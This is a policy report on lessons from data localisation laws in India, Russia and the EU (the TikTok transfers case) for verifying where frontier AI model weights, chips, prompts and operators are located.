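# Lessons from data residency law for verifying where frontier AI models are run and stored

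## What it means for data or a model to be in a place

Data residency is a requirement or promise to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a named country or region. Companies can promise residency by contract, and governments can require it through data localisation laws. These laws cover company accounts, health records, payment data and government files. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, counted 96 such laws in 40 countries by early 2023. They wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

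Governments could write similar rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce answers, which is called inference.

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, but running it takes a lot of hardware. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the smallest set-up in the model's official guide for long inputs on either of two common types of Nvidia chip uses 16 chips. Many organisations therefore pay a hosting company to run such a model for them, and they rely on that company to tell them where it runs.

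### Four things a rule could locate

Suppose a hospital in Lyon sends a patient's scan to an American company's model. The company keeps its master copy of the weights in Oregon. The chips that answer the hospital are in Frankfurt, in a building that belongs to a cloud firm. An engineer in Seattle can log in to the system and update it. A rule that "the model must be in Europe" could refer to any of these:

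- the stored weights;
- the chips that run them;
- the users' prompts and the model's outputs;
- the people who can operate the system.

A model's weights have to be in the chips' memory while it runs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on the theft of weights, describes deployments that keep the same weights loaded for long periods and serve millions of requests from them. Every site that runs a model therefore also stores it, but weights can also be stored on a disk in a country with no chips suitable for running the model.

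The operators usually belong to more than one organisation. When an AI company rents its chips, it controls the software, while the cloud firm owns and runs the machines. A rule about who may access the system has to cover staff at both companies.

### Four kinds of residency rule

Del Giovane and colleagues sort localisation laws by how freely they let data leave the country. ECIPE's *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, a classification by a Brussels trade think tank, adds rules that require local access, making four kinds in total.

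- Keep a copy here. The UK's Companies Act 2006 lets a company hold its accounting records abroad if a copy stays in the UK at all times.
- Keep it only here. Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019, as Del Giovane and colleagues describe it, requires firms to store, manage and process all data in Indonesia, unless the storage technology is unavailable there.
- Send it abroad only on conditions. Australia's law on electronic health records lets the system's operator take records overseas if they contain no personal or identifying information.
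- Let only certain people reach it. In New Brunswick, Canada, public bodies must ensure that people open personal health records only from within Canada, with exceptions such as the patient's consent.

Access rules matter because someone can read a file from another continent without moving it. China's regulator addressed this in 2022 by defining an "outbound transfer" to include viewing or downloading data from abroad, and European data protection law raises the same issue. A company can also sell restricted access as a product. Amazon Web Services told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that only European staff may enter the data centres of its European "sovereign cloud" or provide technical support for it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

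Some governments have decided that access to data is enough, wherever it is stored. Until 2015, Denmark required firms to keep their bookkeeping records in the country unless they met conditions for storing them abroad. It now lets firms store the records anywhere, provided that Danish authorities can access them without difficulty. If a rule on AI models has a similar purpose, such as letting a regulator examine a model, a duty to give access may achieve it with much less to verify.

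### Presence and exclusivity

A presence claim is the claim that something is in a given place. An exclusivity claim adds that it is nowhere else. Indonesia's rule requires exclusivity, whereas the UK's accounting rule requires only presence, which a company can show by producing the copy when an official asks for it.

Suppose a company says it keeps a model's weights in a data centre near Oslo. An inspector can establish presence by going there, finding the file and checking that it matches the registered model. The visit doesn't show whether there is also a backup in Singapore or a copy on an employee's drive. To show that the weights are nowhere else, the inspector would have to rule out every other place, and one overlooked copy would make the claim of exclusivity false. Weights are also easy to copy, and copying leaves the original unchanged.

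More than two thirds of the data localisation measures that Del Giovane and colleagues counted both require local storage and ban transfer. It is harder to prove that data has not been transferred than to prove that it is stored locally.

The same difficulty affects prompts. In *DICOMPUTE*, a design for spreading inference over many machines, Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) express residency as the condition that a request may go to a machine only if the machine's territory is approved for that request. They want engineers to test this condition during retries, machine failures, log collection and emergency fallback as well as in normal running, since a system that places a thousand answers correctly can still send a retry to the wrong place.

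Chips are easier to track because factories make them in countable numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking each advanced chip from manufacture onwards, and note that fewer than 20 plants make the newest ones. They do not want a treaty to depend on finding secret data centres. AI chips are hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance, although a site with more than 50,000 of them might be detectable. The plan has a gap because millions of chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

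Weights don't leave a factory, so nobody can count copies in this way. For a running model, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, with close monitoring of that site. A claim that the weights exist only there would then depend on that security and on trust that no copy left before it was in place.

### Residency, legal control and confidentiality

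States claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own nationals and companies abroad, so the location of data or a model does not settle which government can give orders about it. In 2018, for example, Congress used the CLOUD Act to add section 2713 to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The section requires providers of communication or remote computing services to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. It covers customers' communications and records, so it bears more directly on prompts and outputs than on a developer's own weights.

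heise online's *Not sovereign* reports what this means for a European customer. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft, asked whether the company would never pass French data to the US government without French consent, could not guarantee it under oath, though he added that it had never happened. At the 2026 hearing Microsoft's French president stressed the limits of the law: a judge must approve each demand for content, on probable cause of a specific serious crime.

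US companies operate much of the computing hosted in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US firms operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. Even so, a government that requires local hosting may well get a data centre whose operator is subject to US authority.

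Whoever controls the operator can also decide who uses a model, wherever it runs. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A month earlier, Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, described a dispute among G7 countries over whether governments can cut off such access.

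Confidentiality is also separate from residency. A hospital that runs a model in its own basement has residency, but the machine's administrators may still be able to read every prompt, as Kakkad and colleagues point out. Confidential computing addresses this by running software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how this hides the weights from the cloud firm and the prompts from the model's provider. The protection works the same way in any country, so it does not ensure residency.

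Confidentiality can, however, weaken legal control. AWS told the French inquiry that a company can hand over only what it can technically read, and that its own staff cannot access some of its systems. If the technology works as AWS describes, it protects data from foreign court orders better than the server's location does.

### The evidence on offer

Five kinds of evidence recur in disputes over location, and they differ mainly in how far the checker must trust the party under scrutiny.

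- The operator's word. The name of a model on a hosting service belongs here: *Ventor-QTest* treats it as a claim that carries no cryptographic proof. An oath adds a penalty for lying.
- Documents, such as contracts, chip registries and logs. On one major cloud service, according to *HACO* (2026), customers can look up in a log which region handled a request. The cloud company produces the log.
- Audits and inspections. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check a random sample of declared chips and leave cameras behind. This needs no new technology, but it does need a government willing to admit the inspectors.
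- Network measurement. A server at a known position, called a landmark, times another machine's reply. The round-trip time sets an upper limit on how far away that machine can be.
- Hardware statements. In remote attestation a chip signs a statement about its own identity and the software it is running. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret signing key can forge the statement elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips would resist a capable state.

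Whether verification works depends as much on who is likely to cheat as on the method. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. None was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Evidence that satisfies a hospital about its supplier may therefore do little to convince a government about a rival.

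### Why fix a model's location, and why not

Governments justify localisation laws on grounds of privacy, regulators' access to records, national security, protection of critical systems and the growth of domestic industry, according to Del Giovane and colleagues, who warn that the stated reason may not be the real one. Some of these motives carry over to AI. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI about training frontier AI there. Training models in Australia might still not give the country everything it wants. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* makes a related point about the government's "Australian eyes only" marking, which can protect a secret but does not determine who controls an AI capability built from it.

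A customer's interest is narrower. A hospital, for example, may need identifiable scans to stay on approved machines but care little where the master copy of the weights is. By contrast, if two states agree to limit dangerous AI development, each mainly wants to know where the other's chips are, because it cannot check what is running on chips it cannot locate. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade such an agreement.

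The most common objection to data localisation is its cost. In a business survey cited by Del Giovane and colleagues, localisation raised the cost of managing data by 15–55%, depending on the type of rule. The respondents were the firms that pay these costs, so the upper end deserves some caution. *Sovereign AI* (2025) adds that banning foreign cloud providers can hurt smaller economies in particular.

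Resilience can also be a reason not to require a fixed location. AWS told the French inquiry that after Russia's invasion in February 2022 it helped Ukraine secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government bodies, out of reach of strikes on local data centres. AWS has a commercial interest in that account, but the danger was real, and a strict "only here" rule would have kept the data in Ukraine, within reach of those strikes.

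By 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries banned data localisation, each with its own exceptions. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids members from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. Under that wording, a member would need an exception to order a foreign company to run its model on local servers.

The privacy objection is specific to verification. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run. A regulator that checks the location of every request could end up with a record of who asked what.

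These distinctions turn any residency regime, legal or technical, into something that can be compared with the others by asking four things:

- What had to be where: weights, chips, prompts or people, and was the claim one of presence or of exclusivity?
- What evidence did the operator offer?
- Who found the breach, if anyone did?
- What followed?

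## India's payment data rule and Russia's personal data rule

India and Russia have both used data localisation laws against well-known American companies, but their initial requirements differed. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment data to be stored only in India, though companies may process it abroad briefly. From 2015, Russia required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in a database in Russia, but for almost ten years it let them hold copies elsewhere. India therefore had to check that companies stored no payment data abroad, while Russia at first had to check only that the data was in Russia.

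### India's rule and the 24-hour allowance

The Reserve Bank of India's circular *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave payment companies six months to store all their data on Indian payments "in a system only in India". The rule covered the full details of each transaction from end to end. If part of a payment took place abroad, the company could also store the data on that part there.

Companies had to report compliance by 15 October 2018. By the end of that year they also had to file a System Audit Report, approved by their board and written by an auditor from a list kept by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Reserve Bank of India said it made the rule because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by payment companies and their suppliers.

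Card networks process payments in data centres around the world, and companies asked whether they could go on doing so. The bank answered in June 2019 with a list of clarifications, the Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data*, which has the same title as the circular. They set these terms:

- A company may process an Indian payment abroad, but it must then delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner.
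- Settlement may also take place abroad, in close to real time, but the data must still end up only in India.
- If a customer disputes a charge weeks later, the company must fetch the record from India. It may not keep a foreign copy for that purpose.
- A foreign regulator may see the data if the Reserve Bank approves.

The allowance made the rule harder to check. A plain "only in India" rule would make any copy abroad a breach, but under the 2019 terms a copy abroad is a breach only if it is too old. An auditor therefore needs to know when each record arrived and when the company deleted it. That information comes mostly from the company's own logs, because it is technically hard to prove from outside that a machine has deleted a file. The clarifications listed storage, database maintenance, restoration from backup and security as subjects for the audit report. The list was open-ended but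 did not include deletion abroad.

Inference could fit the same pattern. A hospital could send a prompt to a chip in another country and get an answer seconds later, with nothing left behind if the operator really deletes the data. The allowance suits model weights less well, because a site that serves a model keeps the weights loaded for as long as it has customers.

### How the Reserve Bank learned where the data was

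The fullest account is a sworn statement that the Reserve Bank of India filed in the Supreme Court in December 2020. Binoy Viswam, who brought the case, alleged that the bank had softened its rule in 2019 to accommodate WhatsApp and Google. The bank denied this and in its defense described what it knew about each company and how it had learned it.

All these companies offered payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant transfers between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) owns UPI and decides which apps may use it. The Reserve Bank regulates NPCI but not the apps, so it sent its questions to NPCI, which relied on the apps and their auditors.

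For Amazon, the bank cited a November 2018 letter in which NPCI reported that the company complied. For Google, it cited a letter from January 2020, fifteen months after the deadline. NPCI wrote that it had assessed an Ernst & Young audit report and found that Google stored all its payment data only in India. The statement does not mention any check by the Reserve Bank itself on either company.

WhatsApp received closer attention because a campaign group had taken the matter to court. In August 2019 WhatsApp's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the company had complied and had given its audit report to NPCI. The judges wanted NPCI to review the report and the Reserve Bank to tell the court whether WhatsApp had complied.

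The bank read the audit report, a follow-up review and NPCI's comments. It concluded that WhatsApp was storing some payment data outside India for longer than the rule allowed, and identified five failings. According to Elets News Network's *WhatsApp can't roll out its payment services* (2019), the data included transaction IDs and retrieval reference numbers. Entrackr, an Indian technology news site, reported that WhatsApp's Indian facility held only copies while the originals stayed on its other servers, an arrangement that would have satisfied a presence rule.

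The Reserve Bank also told NPCI to make sure WhatsApp kept no payment data abroad in hashed, de-identified or encrypted form. Hashing turns data into a short code that can be matched against the same data later. Without this instruction, a company could have deleted the readable records and kept a disguised version. A rule on model weights would need a similar clause, since anyone with the key can recover the original from an encrypted backup, and a compressed version of a model may be nearly as useful as the original.

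WhatsApp could not expand beyond a trial with at most one million users until it fixed the five failings. Inc42's *WhatsApp Payments Tells SC Its Fully Compliant With RBI’s Data Norms* reported that the work took significant engineering time over seven months. Deloitte, another approved auditor, certified the last three fixes, and NPCI accepted them in June 2020. That November, NPCI let WhatsApp offer payments to up to 20 million users.

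This is the best public evidence that India's audits could reveal data held abroad, but it does not show that they could reveal a hidden copy. The Reserve Bank found the problem by reading WhatsApp's own paperwork, so the company had evidently not concealed the relevant systems from its auditor. Neither the sworn statement nor the bank's notices about card networks describe an auditor finding a copy that a company had tried to hide. Perhaps no such copies existed, but an auditor who examines only the systems a company lists will not find a copy on a system the company left out.

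### The bans on card networks

In April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India issued its first penalties under the rule, according to Bloomberg News' *India Penalizes Amex, Diners For Flouting Data-Storage Rules*. It barred American Express and Diners Club from adding new customers in India (*RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). In July it did the same to Mastercard, noting that the company had had plenty of time and "adequate opportunities" to comply (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). Existing customers of all three companies could keep using their cards.

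| Company | Start of ban | End of ban | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 | 9 November 2021 | about 6 months |
| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | about 11 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | about 16 months |

The orders do not explain how the Reserve Bank established the breaches. In Mastercard's case, unnamed people familiar with the decision gave an account to Reuters, which NDTV published as *Mastercard Gives New Audit To India After Ban Over Data Handling* (2021). Mastercard had opened a storage site in Pune in 2018, but it still processed part of each Indian transaction abroad. Deloitte audited the arrangement and reported in April 2021. The Reserve Bank found the report unsatisfactory because it did not clearly state how long Mastercard took to delete the data abroad. The Reserve Bank granted several extensions, the last of which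 expired on 9 July. When Mastercard then asked for more time, the Reserve Bank imposed the ban.

If this account is right, Mastercard lost access to new customers because it had not shown that it deleted Indian card data in time, not because anyone found a copy on a foreign server. Placing the burden of proof on the company is probably the most useful part of the Indian design for anyone writing a rule on AI models. A regulator can seldom prove that a copy exists abroad, but it can refuse a licence until the company provides satisfactory evidence.

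Mastercard's account is consistent with this. In The Free Press Journal's *Mastercard says submitted audit report to RBI showing compliance with data storage*, the company said that the RBI had asked for clarifications in April and that it hired Deloitte for a supplemental audit in response. It filed the new report on 20 July, six days after the RBI announced the ban. The ban lasted almost eleven more months, so either the report was not enough or the RBI took a long time to accept it.

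Little is on record about what satisfied the Reserve Bank of India. Its *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd* (2021) gives "satisfactory compliance" as the only reason. The bank repeated the phrase for Mastercard (Reserve Bank of India, 2022) and American Express (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). American Express credited its "significant local investments in technology, infrastructure, and resources", as quoted in The Business Standard's *India c.bank lifts curbs on AmEx after compliance on data rules*. That suggests it built new systems in India, but another company could not tell from these notices what evidence it would need to produce.

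### Russia and the blocking of LinkedIn

President Putin signed Russia's Federal Law 242-FZ in July 2014, and it took effect in September 2015. According to the law firm Cooley, officials presented it as a way to give citizens more control over their data and as a security measure during the Ukrainian crisis. The law covers almost any organisation that decides how to process personal data, whereas India's rule covers one licensed industry.

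The law required anyone collecting Russian citizens' personal data to record, store, update and retrieve it "using databases located in the territory of the Russian Federation" (translation by the law firm Lidings). Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, interprets this in its guide *Data Localization Laws* as a rule about where a company first records and stores the data. The company could then send a copy abroad under the separate rules on cross-border transfers.

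Roskomnadzor, the regulator for telecoms, media and personal data, chose LinkedIn for what Elterman, in *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*, describes as apparently the first major test of the law. A Moscow district court ruled against LinkedIn on 4 August 2016. Nobody from the company attended the hearing, as Hogan Lovells' *Moscow court upholds ruling to block LinkedIn in Russia for non-compliance* notes, and the press learned of the judgment only on 25 October, according to Noerr's *LinkedIn faces ban in Russia* (2016). The Moscow City Court rejected LinkedIn's appeal on 10 November, and a week later Roskomnadzor ordered telecoms companies to block the site.

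Roskomnadzor appears to have inferred where the data was from LinkedIn's failure to send documents. It complained that the company had "failed to provide documents on moving personal databases to Russia", as quoted in IBTimes' *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data*. TASS's *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn* (2016) reports that on appeal, LinkedIn's lawyer attacked the evidence and argued that the regulator had sued the wrong company, because LinkedIn Ireland handled the data of users outside the United States. The Russian law firm MGAP studied the full ruling, and its *A brief overview of the litigation between Roskomnadzor and Linkedin Corporation* identifies the decisive point as LinkedIn's lack of a database in Russia, which meant its argument about corporate structure carried little weight.

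If a company offers no proof that it complies with a presence rule, it is reasonable to infer that it probably doesn't. A company with servers in Moscow can show a lease, an invoice or the machines themselves, and it has good reason to do so if it would otherwise be blocked. The inference would be much weaker for an exclusivity rule, because even an honest company has no such proof to show.

The court based the block on the localisation breach and also on its finding that LinkedIn had processed information about people who had never registered with the site or accepted its user agreement, according to the law firm Hunton. The case therefore doesn't show whether a Russian court would block a large site only because of where it kept its data.

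According to IBTimes, Roskomnadzor was saying by November 2016 that Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had taken the necessary steps to move personal data to Russia. TASS suggested that Twitter and Facebook might be blocked next.

### Russia's stricter wording since July 2025

Some companies satisfied the original law with little effort. According to the law firm Denuo, they often used a Russian database only as a formality before passing the data abroad. The data reached a server in Russia first, so the company could produce the database if Roskomnadzor asked, but its real operations did not move.

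Russia later turned the duty into a prohibition. According to ALRUD (2025), Law 23-FZ bars companies that collect Russians' personal data from using databases outside Russia to record, store, update or retrieve it, with a few exceptions, from 1 July 2025. Denuo warned that the purely formal arrangements might now be illegal.

Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how far the ban reaches. SHINE's *Russia to ban overseas storage of personal data starting July 1*, citing Russian media, reported that companies could no longer use a foreign database at any stage of processing. Lawyers at EPAM (2025) advised clients to set up one procedure for collecting data and another for using or transferring it afterward, which implies that some transfers remain possible. The law's wording fits this narrower reading better, since the ban applies "when personal data is collected".

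On either reading, Roskomnadzor's job is harder than it was in 2016, when it could ask a company for proof of a Russian database and take a failure to reply as evidence that there wasn't one. Now a company can have a Russian database and still break the law by also using a foreign one. An official could fill in a form on the company's website and trace which server receives the data, but that would not show where the server forwards it, or whether it does so during collection or afterwards.

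### Did the rules work because companies needed the market?

A common explanation for successful localisation rules is that the companies were easy to identify and needed the country's customers. India's experience mostly supports this explanation. Nobody may run a payment system in India without the Reserve Bank's authorisation, so the bank had a complete list of the operators it needed to check. All three banned card networks eventually satisfied the bank, and WhatsApp spent months rebuilding its systems to move beyond its trial.

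American Express had only about 1.4 million credit cards in India in June 2022, 1.7% of the country's total. It still chose to invest and wait out a ban of nearly sixteen months, so a company may value future growth in a market much more than its current share would suggest.

Russia's experience shows that identifying a company is not enough to make it comply. Roskomnadzor knew who LinkedIn was, and LinkedIn said it had millions of members in Russia, but the company had not moved its databases by the time the block took effect.

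Public dependence on a service can also make a regulator reluctant to enforce its rule. The Reserve Bank told the Supreme Court that it had taken no disruptive action against Google and WhatsApp because people were already using their payment services when the rule came out, and it wanted to avoid harming the public. Amazon had not yet started its service, and NPCI let it start only once it complied. The bans on card networks spared existing customers for a similar reason, and the first ban came two and a half years after the compliance deadline.

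A government that wants to control where a frontier model runs is better off setting its conditions before the model goes on sale, because a threat to switch it off is less believable once hospitals and ministries rely on it. A ban on new customers is a useful middle course, since it limits the company's growth while existing users keep their service.

Exclusion from a market only works against those who want to sell in it. It could put pressure on a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or on a cloud firm that hosts models for others. It would not affect a thief who has copied the weights, a state that runs a model for its own use, or an organisation that has downloaded an open model and uses it privately. These parties are also the most likely to keep a copy in a place auditors don't know about.

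### Compliance on paper

Sceptics can reply that nobody measured whether these rules worked, and that the visible evidence of compliance was paperwork. In India, the company hired the auditor, its board approved the report, and the Reserve Bank read it. The Reserve Bank denied in court that it was itself responsible for auditing companies that use UPI.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Oversight Framework for Financial Market Infrastructures (FMIs) and Retail Payment Systems (RPSs)* (2020), the bank's officials may enter any premises where a payment system operates and inspect the computers there, but the framework excluded card networks from on-site inspection. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, attributes this to the networks being established in foreign jurisdictions. The bank supervised them through written returns and yearly system audits, and promised to look into visits,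 starting with meetings with executives and overseas regulators. It therefore did not inspect the sites where the networks had to delete data within a day.

From April 2021, the Reserve Bank of India also required chief executives or managing directors of payment companies to sign a compliance certificate twice a year, according to Inc42's *RBI tightens security norms for payments companies with 200 Mn users compromised*. Having to sign gives a senior person a reason to ask questions inside the company, which may well prevent careless breaches, but the regulator learns nothing new from the signature about what is on a server in another country.

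The sceptics' case can be overstated. The Reserve Bank had to examine the reports it received to find WhatsApp's five failings, and if the Reuters sources are right, it also noticed a gap in a Deloitte report that Mastercard had been willing to submit. Careful reading caught companies that were slow or that understood the rule differently. But the public record, including the Reserve Bank's notices and sworn statement, contains no sign of any test of the foreign systems themselves, such as a surprise inspection or a search for a known transaction after its 24-hour limit had passed. The true rate of compliance could therefore be high or low.

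There is even less evidence from Russia. Only Roskomnadzor's own statements support its list of companies that had complied, and Denuo's remark about formal databases suggests that some of the compliance meant little in practice.

### Surveillance and protectionism

Critics also argue that such laws serve governments more than the people whose data they cover. India's rule is partly open to this charge because its stated purpose was to give the regulator access to data. Visa, Mastercard and the US government asked India to reconsider the rule for that reason, according to The Paypers' *India lifts restrictions on American Express*. The Reserve Bank told the Supreme Court that it also wanted to protect citizens' privacy, but in the same statement it said the rule concerned only storage, "not data sharing or privacy".

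A central bank has good reasons to look at payment records, such as investigating fraud or a failing company. It is less clear that it needs the only copy, since a duty to give access, like Denmark's for bookkeeping records, might have met the Indian rule's stated aim. The rule also gives the Reserve Bank control over other governments' access, because foreign regulators need its consent to receive the data.

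The charge of protectionism is based on who gained from the bans. While they were in force, Indian banks and financial start-ups could largely offer new customers only cards from Visa or from RuPay, a domestic network that NPCI promotes. The Reserve Bank of India also has an interest in RuPay's success. Its *Payment and Settlement Systems and Information Technology* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, lists the expansion of RuPay and UPI abroad among the year's work. Because the bank promotes one competitor and can suspend the others, it has a conflict of interest. But Visa, which is also American, benefited from the same bans, and the bank lifted them once it was satisfied. The conflict is a reason to want the bank's findings published, but it doesn't show that the breaches were invented.

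In Russia, the worry is political control. The free-speech organisation Article 19 called the LinkedIn judgment a threat to social media (*Russia*, 2016). Whatever the localisation law does for users' control over their own data, a site that obeys it puts that data on machines that Russian authorities can seize, and a site that refuses can be blocked in Russia.

This objection would be stronger for model weights. A government that requires a developer to store weights on its territory gains physical access to the machines that hold them, and its officials could copy the model. If several countries imposed such a rule, the developer would have to keep a copy in each, and thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

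## TikTok's European data and the servers in China

The European Union lets companies store Europeans' personal data almost anywhere, provided they can show that it is as well protected there as in the EU. India's and Russia's rules instead specify where data must be stored. A dispute over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, shows how a regulator checks compliance with a rule like the EU's. During an inquiry that began in 2021, TikTok told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it stored no European users' data in China. In 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there.

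### How Europe controls transfers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A company that wants to send personal data out of the EEA has three legal routes:

- An adequacy decision. Under Article 45, the European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately. Companies may then send data there without further permission.
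- Safeguards. Under Article 46, the exporter can provide protection itself. Many companies use standard contractual clauses, a contract approved by the Commission in which the recipient promises to protect the data.
- An exception. Article 49 allows a transfer if, for example, the person has explicitly consented after learning of the risks.

China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on the standard clauses. Such a contract binds the companies that sign it, but not the police or intelligence services of the country where the data goes.

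The EU's Court of Justice addressed that weakness in July 2020 in a case known as Schrems II, after Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian campaigner who had complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The court struck down the adequacy decision then in force for the US. It kept the standard clauses but made exporters responsible for checking that they work. The Data Protection Commission (2025) describes the resulting duties in its summary of the TikTok decision. In practice an exporter has to take these steps:

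1. Study the laws and practices of the destination country, including its government's powers to obtain data.
2. If the clauses alone are not enough, add "supplementary measures", such as encryption or limits on access.
3. If the data would still lack protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, stop sending it.

No regulator approves the exporter's assessment in advance, but the exporter must be able to defend it later. Ireland's High Court confirmed in June 2026 that a regulator can find a breach by identifying a gap in the assessment. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing on the ruling by the law firm Arthur Cox, the regulator does not have to investigate the foreign country's laws itself. As with India's card networks, the company bears the burden of proof.

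### Why remote access counts as a transfer

During the period that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) examined, TikTok stored its European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but ByteDance staff in China could log in and read some of it for engineering, maintenance and development work. The DPC learned this from TikTok during routine supervision, according to its full decision (Data Protection Commission, 2025). In 2021 a Dutch campaign group and the French regulator also asked the DPC to look into TikTok's data transfers.

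The DPC treated this remote access as a transfer to China. According to PPC Land's *Irish regulator rules remote access constitutes data transfer*, it reasoned that the data was in effect processed in China even though it was stored elsewhere. If an engineer in Beijing reads a record on a screen, a computer in Beijing has to hold that record, however briefly. In a podcast on the High Court's ruling, Bateman gives the example of data in the working memory of an engineer's laptop.

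TikTok argued that the place of storage mattered more than the place of access because, as it read Chinese law, the authorities cannot compel anyone to hand over data that is not stored in China. The DPC rejected this argument because remote access still put the data on computer systems in China, and TikTok had not established whether Chinese security laws could apply to it there. TikTok had already accepted that parts of those laws fell short of EU standards, so its defence depended heavily on the claim that it stored no European data in China.

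A model hosted in Frankfurt would raise the same issue. If an engineer in Seattle can read a patient's prompt on that system, the prompt has been transferred to the United States under the GDPR. The law would also cover the model's weights only if they count as personal data.

### The helpdesk in China

In February 2024 the DPC asked TikTok whether remote access involved storing any data in China, even temporarily. More than a year later, TikTok told the DPC that its assurances had been wrong.

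| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2024 | The DPC asks about storage in China |
| 11 March 2024 | TikTok replies to the DPC's questions |
| February 2025 | TikTok discovers European data on servers in China |
| 21 February 2025 | The DPC sends its draft decision to TikTok and other European regulators |
| 21 March 2025 | TikTok warns the DPC that some earlier statements need correction |
| 11 April 2025 | TikTok sets out the inaccuracies in a letter |
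| 30 April 2025 | The DPC adopts its decision |
| 4 July 2025 | The DPC opens a new inquiry into the storage |

The data was in OnCall, TikTok's internal helpdesk, which ran in China. Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*, a High Court judgment on whether to pause the DPC's orders, describes how support agents, in a limited number of cases, put personal data in a free text field meant only for summaries of technical problems. A small number of those entries concerned European users.

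TikTok found the error itself, and in July 2025 it credited the monitoring it had set up under Project Clover, its European data protection programme. The Data Protection Commission (2025) gave only the month of discovery in its press release on the fine, so the delay can only be estimated. TikTok took three to seven weeks to warn the DPC and six to ten weeks to explain what was wrong. Mulcahy treats the message of 21 March as the disclosure, while the DPC's summary dates the disclosure to April. TikTok said it had removed the data from China.

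A company may need several weeks to find out which records are affected and how they got there. But on 14 March, after discovering the problem, TikTok asked the DPC to withdraw the draft decision, alleging "fundamental errors of fact". It did not tell the DPC until a week later that its own statements needed correcting.

The DPC expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information but limited its decision to remote access. It had relied on TikTok's assurance that remote access was the only kind of transfer when preparing the case (Data Protection Commission, *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers*, 2025). The new inquiry examines whether the storage itself was lawful.

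The error is a warning for anyone who plans to verify where an AI system's data is stored. A list of TikTok's user databases would probably not have included a helpdesk, and nobody had to copy a database to put the data in China. Prompts could leave an approved region in the same way if an engineer pasted a user's question into a bug report. Weights are less likely to leave this way because the files are so large.

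### The fine and the order to stop

The DPC fined TikTok €530 million for two breaches:

- €485 million for sending data to China without verifying, guaranteeing and demonstrating that it would be protected there to the EU's standard. This covered transfers from July 2020 to May 2023.
- €45 million for failing to give users proper information about the transfers. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy did not name China, nor did it explain that staff there could read data stored in Singapore and the United States. TikTok corrected this in December 2022.

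The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers, with six months to prepare. Once a second order took effect, any European data that was in China because of remote access could no longer be processed there, according to the DPC's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited*. Regulators from across the EEA could have objected to the draft, but none did.

The DPC imposed the larger fine because TikTok had not shown that the data was as well protected in China as in Europe. Mulcahy noted that the DPC had not found that the protection in China was worse. TikTok used this distinction in court to argue that the actual risk to users was low.

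To obey the order, TikTok said, it would have to cut off its staff in China from most of the European data they used and move thousands of jobs to other countries. It did not expect to return to full capacity until 2029. An accountant hired by TikTok estimated that it would lose $1.7 billion in profit in the EEA over three years, and that other parts of the group would spend $3.1 billion more on staff. The DPC's expert questioned how he calculated these figures, but Mulcahy found the evidence of large losses "robust".

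These figures come from a company trying to avoid the order, so they may be too high. Still, they suggest that a rule about who can access a system may be much more disruptive than one about where the servers are. An AI company with engineers in several countries could face a similar problem if a government allowed only local staff to operate its model.

### Project Clover and its outside monitor

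TikTok told the DPC about Project Clover in March 2023, seven weeks before the DPC issued its provisional findings. It described the project as a "secure enclave" for European users' data. The main parts are:

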